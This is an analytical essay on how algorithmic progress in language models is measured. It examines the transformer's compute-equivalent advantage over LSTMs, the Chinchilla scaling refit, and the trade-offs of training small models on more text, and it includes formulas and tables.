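| Compute of the starting model (FLOP) | Extra compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer | Compute a transformer saves in matching the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 29 times | 13 times |
| 10^19 | 130 times | 40 times |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1,400 times | 230 times |
| 10^25 | 12,000 times | 1,200 times |

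The published 3,360-fold total uses the larger kind of number, since 352 times 3.7 is about 1,300. The formal definition in the paper's appendix holds the older model's compute fixed, which corresponds to the smaller kind. Neither is wrong. The larger number measures how much compute it would take to build a 2023 model with 2012 methods, while the smaller measures how much compute a developer with a good LSTM could have saved by switching to the transformer.

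The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

This could explain part of the steady trend that Ho and colleagues found. Their formula gives transformers the same percentage advantage at every scale. If the real advantage grew, and training runs grew every year as well, the fit could credit the growth to the calendar. Byrnes gives the example of a transformer whose lead over LSTMs is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. Even if nobody had invented anything in between, Epoch's method would show an extra tenfold gain. (He puts this at 50% a year,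 but tenfold over seven years is 39%.)

### How reliable the extrapolation is

The largest transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 × N × D. The curves must be extended by a factor of about 65,000 to reach 1.3 × 10^22, so small errors in the exponents can change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP and changed the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, the 3,360-fold total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept K fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is less informative because it also changes the measured losses. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling still made up most of the total in both cases.

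The LSTM results are less reliable than the transformer results, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design with short runs at a range of sizes, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study. One of those settings was dropout, a technique for preventing overfitting, and switching it off lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same reduction would take about eight times more compute. More tuning might find similar improvements, and if they helped larger LSTMs more than smaller ones, the gap between the exponents would shrink.

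The LSTMs also have only one layer, while the biggest transformer has 16. In the biggest LSTM, the table that turns tokens into vectors takes up about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters (384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens), which leaves about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. Using one layer was reasonable at the sizes tested, since two-layer LSTMs did worse at all of them, but we can learn little from these models about how a well-designed LSTM a thousand times larger would perform.

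All the models saw passages of just 128 tokens, which may have favoured the LSTM because the transformers had little chance to use their strength on long contexts. But training corrected the LSTM over stretches of only 32 tokens at a time, which probably made longer patterns harder for it to learn.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) reports the same irreducible loss for LSTMs and transformers trained on speech, which supports using a single value of 1.9 for every design. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it also shows steeper scaling for transformers. But in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation, one exponent fit both a transformer and a transformer-LSTM hybrid as the training data grew. The hybrid is still part transformer, so this is only weak evidence about pure LSTMs.

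In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) estimates the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale and says the gain depends on compute. This estimate comes from his team's review of earlier work. Their own experiments, on a GPT-2-style model with about 165 million parameters, tested smaller changes to the transformer.

### Epoch's test for changing exponents

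Ho and colleagues included three formulas in which progress can change the exponents. Model 13 gives transformers their own exponents, model 14 lets the exponents drift over time and allows no other progress, and model 15 combines drifting exponents with the usual kind of progress.

The results count against a steady drift in the exponents. Model 14 predicted the performance of held-out language models about as badly as formulas that assumed no progress, and the fitted drift was tiny. In model 15, the usual kind of progress accounted for most of the gain. Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had been negligible.

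Model 13 tests for a one-time switch to a design with a better exponent rather than a gradual drift. In the appendix's table of errors, it had a lower error than the preferred formula at every strength of fitting penalty, and its best error was about 6% lower. This contradicts the paper's text, which says that the preferred formula outperformed all three alternatives. Among the formulas with no progress over time, separate exponents for transformers cut the best error by about 10%.

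This isn't strong support for Gundlach either. Model 13 has no separate constant for transformers, so its exponents would also absorb an advantage that was the same at every scale. To distinguish that from an advantage that grows with compute, Epoch would need to compare model 13 with the version that has the constant s, which isn't in its table. The experiments remain the better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but their estimates for 2023 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

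### What scale dependence would mean for forecasts

If much of the measured progress depended on growing compute, then progress at a fixed amount of compute was slower than the headline rate. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), J. Tillman uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute kept growing, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Most of the progress at constant compute still comes from the switch to transformers.

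Tillman thinks the paper may even understate how much gains depend on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts designs as giving a constant 2-fold gain, but he cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The gain rose with compute in both studies. He is much less sure about methods applied after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning, whose gains nobody has measured comparably across scales.

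Some supporters of limits on the size of training runs also want to restrict research on algorithms, because they expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year, which would undermine any fixed limit. If past gains depended on larger runs, a limit would stay effective for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Letting compute grow while governments slow algorithmic progress would also work less well than it seems. Tillman argues that at a large enough scale even a badly built transformer obviously beats an LSTM, so researchers would find such innovations sooner or later.

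He doesn't think scale dependence settles whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves through better software alone. Slower past progress at fixed compute suggests such systems would improve more slowly. But each increase in compute may also allow innovations that don't work at smaller scales, in which case the past rate is a poor guide to what these systems could find.

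## What Chinchilla scaling contributed

Besides the transformer, Ho and colleagues put a separate value on one other innovation, Chinchilla scaling, which is DeepMind's 2022 advice on dividing training compute between a larger model and more text. They calculated the compute-equivalent gain from following this advice in an appendix. They also based the statistical model behind the eight-month halving time on the Chinchilla work's formula for loss.

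The headline rate largely leaves out the gain from Chinchilla scaling. If a developer lowers the loss by moving compute from parameters (N) to data (D), the improvement counts as scaling because the statistical model accounts for it through N and D, not the date. The fitted formula doesn't reproduce the Chinchilla advice. Its exponents of 0.083 and 0.030 imply that, as compute (C) increases, the best model size grows as C^0.27 and the best amount of data as C^0.73. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates aren't reliable enough to guide such choices.

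### The two rules

Since training compute (C) is about 6 × parameters (N) × training tokens (D), a developer with a fixed budget can only enlarge the model by training it on less text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, which means roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

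According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Porian and colleagues and Pearce and Song found in 2024 that Kaplan's team had gone wrong because it used small models, left embeddings out of the parameter count, and used a fixed-length warm-up.

Embeddings are mainly the table that turns tokens into vectors, and they make up most of the parameters in small models. One small model in Kaplan's study has about 6.4 million parameters in this table and 0.4 million elsewhere, while a large one has 80 million in the table and 1.47 billion elsewhere. From the small model to the large one, the full parameter count grows about 230-fold, but Kaplan's count, which excludes embeddings, grows 3,750-fold. Even if the best amount of data grew in proportion to the full count, using Kaplan's count would make model size appear to grow with compute, C, as C^0.60 instead of C^0.5.

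The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used a 3,000-step warm-up with about half a million tokens per step, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 80 million parameters would finish training before the warm-up ended. A warm-up that long makes small models seem to need more text than they do, so the need for text appears to grow more slowly with scale than it does.

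### The error in the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann's team estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, varied the model size at fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula for loss. The first two methods supported the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that the team used for Chinchilla, but the fitted formula implied about 70.

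Besiroglu and colleagues traced the mismatch to the fitting program, which stopped early because it averaged the errors across training runs instead of adding them up. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains why that paper gave an implausibly narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent on model size. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

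Rounding made things worse. The DeepMind paper gives the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13%. With the more precise values, the original formula is

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

and the refitted one is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refitted formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. The formula therefore supports DeepMind's practical advice, but it changes the estimate of how much a developer loses by ignoring that advice.

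### Epoch's estimate and its revision

For a range of compute budgets, Ho and colleagues found the model size N and dataset size D that minimise loss under Kaplan's law. They then calculated how much compute a developer following Chinchilla's law would need to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain is the original budget divided by this smaller one.

The calculation in Epoch's paper only makes sense if it uses Kaplan's law to choose the model size and the refitted Chinchilla formula to predict the loss. The paper can't have compared the losses predicted by the two laws directly, because with GPT-3's training compute, Kaplan's law predicts a minimum loss of about 1.73, which is below the Chinchilla formula's irreducible loss of 1.82.

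In March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from Chinchilla scaling at 1.75-fold for models at the scale of GPT-2 and 4-fold at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, the estimates are 1.25-fold and 1.6-fold. They stopped at PaLM because its developers probably trained it before the Chinchilla advice was available, whereas GPT-4 was probably trained afterwards.

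Epoch AI's blog post equates Chinchilla scaling with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. This matches the March version of the paper, whose introduction rounds the gain to between 2-fold and 4-fold, which is one to two doublings at eight months each. The gains in the NeurIPS version equal only about two and a half to five months of progress. On a logarithmic scale, they are 2–5% of the 22,000-fold total, compared with 23% for the transformer.

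Ho and colleagues don't explain why the gain fell. The corrections to their dataset can't be the reason, because this calculation uses only published scaling laws. The refit, which appeared in April 2024 between the two versions, is a likelier explanation, and Besiroglu and Erdil worked on both the refit and the paper. In announcing the refit, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that many results based on the original formula might need revising, and that some of Epoch's own work had relied on it.

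We can test this explanation by repeating the calculation. Kaplan's team published a joint formula for loss in terms of N and D:

L = [(8.8 × 10^13/N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10^13/D]^0.095

Minimising this at each budget makes model size grow as about C^0.56. That is much closer to Chinchilla scaling than the team's own rule of C^0.73, which they derived from a different formula. With Hoffmann's published constants, the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling is about 1.5-fold at 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's scale, and 2.9-fold at PaLM's. With the refitted constants, it is 1.2-fold and 1.5-fold. The refitted results are close to the NeurIPS figures. The results from the published constants fall short of the March figures, so something else may have differed too, but the refit probably explains most of the revision.

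### GPT-3 and PaLM

Epoch's estimate compares two scaling rules, but we can also ask how much compute developers could have saved on real models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter.

Under the refitted formula, the part of GPT-3's loss above the irreducible floor is 0.191. With the same compute, the best choice would have been about 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens, which lowers this part to 0.175. When a developer always chooses the best balance, it falls as C^(−0.178), so the compute-equivalent gain is

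(0.191/0.175)^(1/0.178) ≈ 1.6

The same calculation with the other constants gives larger gains:

| Constants | GPT-3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's, as published | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Hoffmann's, before rounding | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Refitted | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The original constants give larger gains because they make the data term shrink more slowly, which overstates how short of data GPT-3 and PaLM were. Rounding alone accounts for about half of the difference for GPT-3.

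Chinchilla scaling has a small effect on loss. GPT-3's total loss under the refitted formula is about 2.01, and the best balance of model size and training data would have lowered it by 0.016, less than 1%. As with the transformer, a small difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute.

### Why the gain grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain with their own formula. They took N and D from Kaplan's rule, used Hoffmann's published constants to predict the loss, and calculated how much compute the best balance of N and D would need to reach the same loss. Their gain is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and their formula gives about 11-fold at GPT-3's compute. The table also shows the gain with the refitted constants.

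| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule | Gain, published constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 23 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.86 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 3.15 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 0.20 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10^25 | 0.04 | 46 | 17 |

Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule give nearly the same ratio of tokens to parameters at around 10^19 FLOP. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the ratio under Kaplan's rule by a factor of 2.9, while the best ratio stays near 20. Models that follow Kaplan's rule therefore fall further short of data as compute grows, and correcting the ratio saves more compute. If developers had kept the ratio fixed at 1.5, for example, the gain from correcting it would barely have changed with scale under the refitted formula, because the formula's two exponents are almost equal.

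Developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule closely. At GPT-3's compute, the rule calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used a model about a third that size and three times as much data. For PaLM, the rule calls for 2.3 trillion parameters and 180 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than the rule recommends. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what rule many developers used.

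A smaller gain from Chinchilla scaling wouldn't lower their 3,360-fold total for all algorithmic progress. Their experiments measure the combined gain from replacing LSTMs with well-balanced transformers, and the formula only splits that gain between the transformer and the better balance. If developers lost less by following Kaplan, the transformer accounts for more of the combined gain.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes Chinchilla scaling as correcting one mistake in a field that otherwise kept its settings close to the best available. On that view, the saving was real but happened only once, so it is little help in predicting the rate of future progress.

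### Applying the formula to other designs

Hoffmann's team fitted their formula to dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. More than half of the models in Epoch's dataset aren't transformers. Ho and colleagues list this as a limitation, but think their main results should hold. They argue that recurrent networks also follow scaling laws, and that many versions of their formula, as well as simpler methods, give similar rates of progress.

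These arguments are only partly convincing. Gundlach's experiments suggest that LSTMs can follow a scaling law with different exponents, and the estimated rate of progress depends on the exponents. Nearly all versions of the formula add a term for parameters to a term for data, so they would share any error that structure causes. Tracking how much compute later models needed to match an earlier one is a more independent check, but it suggests slower progress than the headline estimate.

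Mixture-of-experts models raise another problem, because a developer can increase their total parameters without increasing training compute proportionally. A formula with a single parameter count N can't represent this, and 6 × N × D overstates the compute if N includes every parameter.

### Why compute alone isn't enough

The paper is about compute, so it would seem simpler to leave out N and D and predict loss from compute and the date:

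L = E + A · e^(−c·t)/C^x

Ho and colleagues tried this and got implausible results. The fitted exponent x was 0.004, so ten times more compute would lower the loss by less than 1%. Because the estimated effect of compute was so weak, the doubling time was only one to five months.

Their main explanation is that the formula ignores the balance between parameters and data. It predicts the same loss for a model with one parameter trained on 10^24 tokens as for a model with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The first model is unrealistic, but the ratio of parameters to data in their dataset varies by more than five orders of magnitude.

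They also point out that a compute-only formula with a realistic exponent falls too steeply. When parameters (N) and data (D) grow together, each grows only as the square root of compute, so the right exponent for compute is about half the exponent for N or D. This can explain a smaller exponent, but not one as low as 0.004.

In Ho and colleagues' table of errors, the compute-only formula has a squared error of about 0.055 on held-out models. The preferred formula did better, at 0.047, but the two formulas without any progress over time did worse, at 0.057 and 0.063. These figures contradict Ho and colleagues' statement that the compute-only formula predicted held-out models far worse than any other they considered. The implausible exponent is the stronger reason to reject it.

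A compute-only formula would have one advantage, since it would count a better balance between parameters and data as algorithmic progress.

### Training past the Chinchilla ratio

Chinchilla scaling minimises the cost of training, but developers also pay to run their models, and that cost grows with model size. Many now train small models on far more text than is optimal under Chinchilla scaling. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens, or more than 1,100 per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter version.

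The refitted formula shows why this can save compute overall. Suppose a developer halves the size of a model with the best balance of parameters and training text, then adds enough text to keep the loss the same. The smaller model needs about 2.5 times as many tokens, or about 100 per parameter, and training it takes 26% more compute. But running it takes half as much. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter in use and six in training, so the smaller model uses less compute overall once users have run about 1.6 times as many tokens through it as the original model's training set contained.

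Cutting a model with the best balance of parameters and training text to a third of its size roughly doubles the training compute needed to reach the same loss. Below about a seventh, no amount of text makes up for the missing parameters. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version is well under a seventh the size of the best-balanced model for the same training compute. Its developers accepted a higher loss in return for a model that is cheap to run.

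Epoch AI's *All articles*, an index of its research, summarises a related result that labs should use similar amounts of compute for training and running models if they can trade one for the other. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that the optimal number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data are of higher quality.

Training compute alone is an incomplete measure of progress. The half-sized model needs 26% more of it to reach the same loss, so it looks less efficient than the original even when it costs less in total to train and run.
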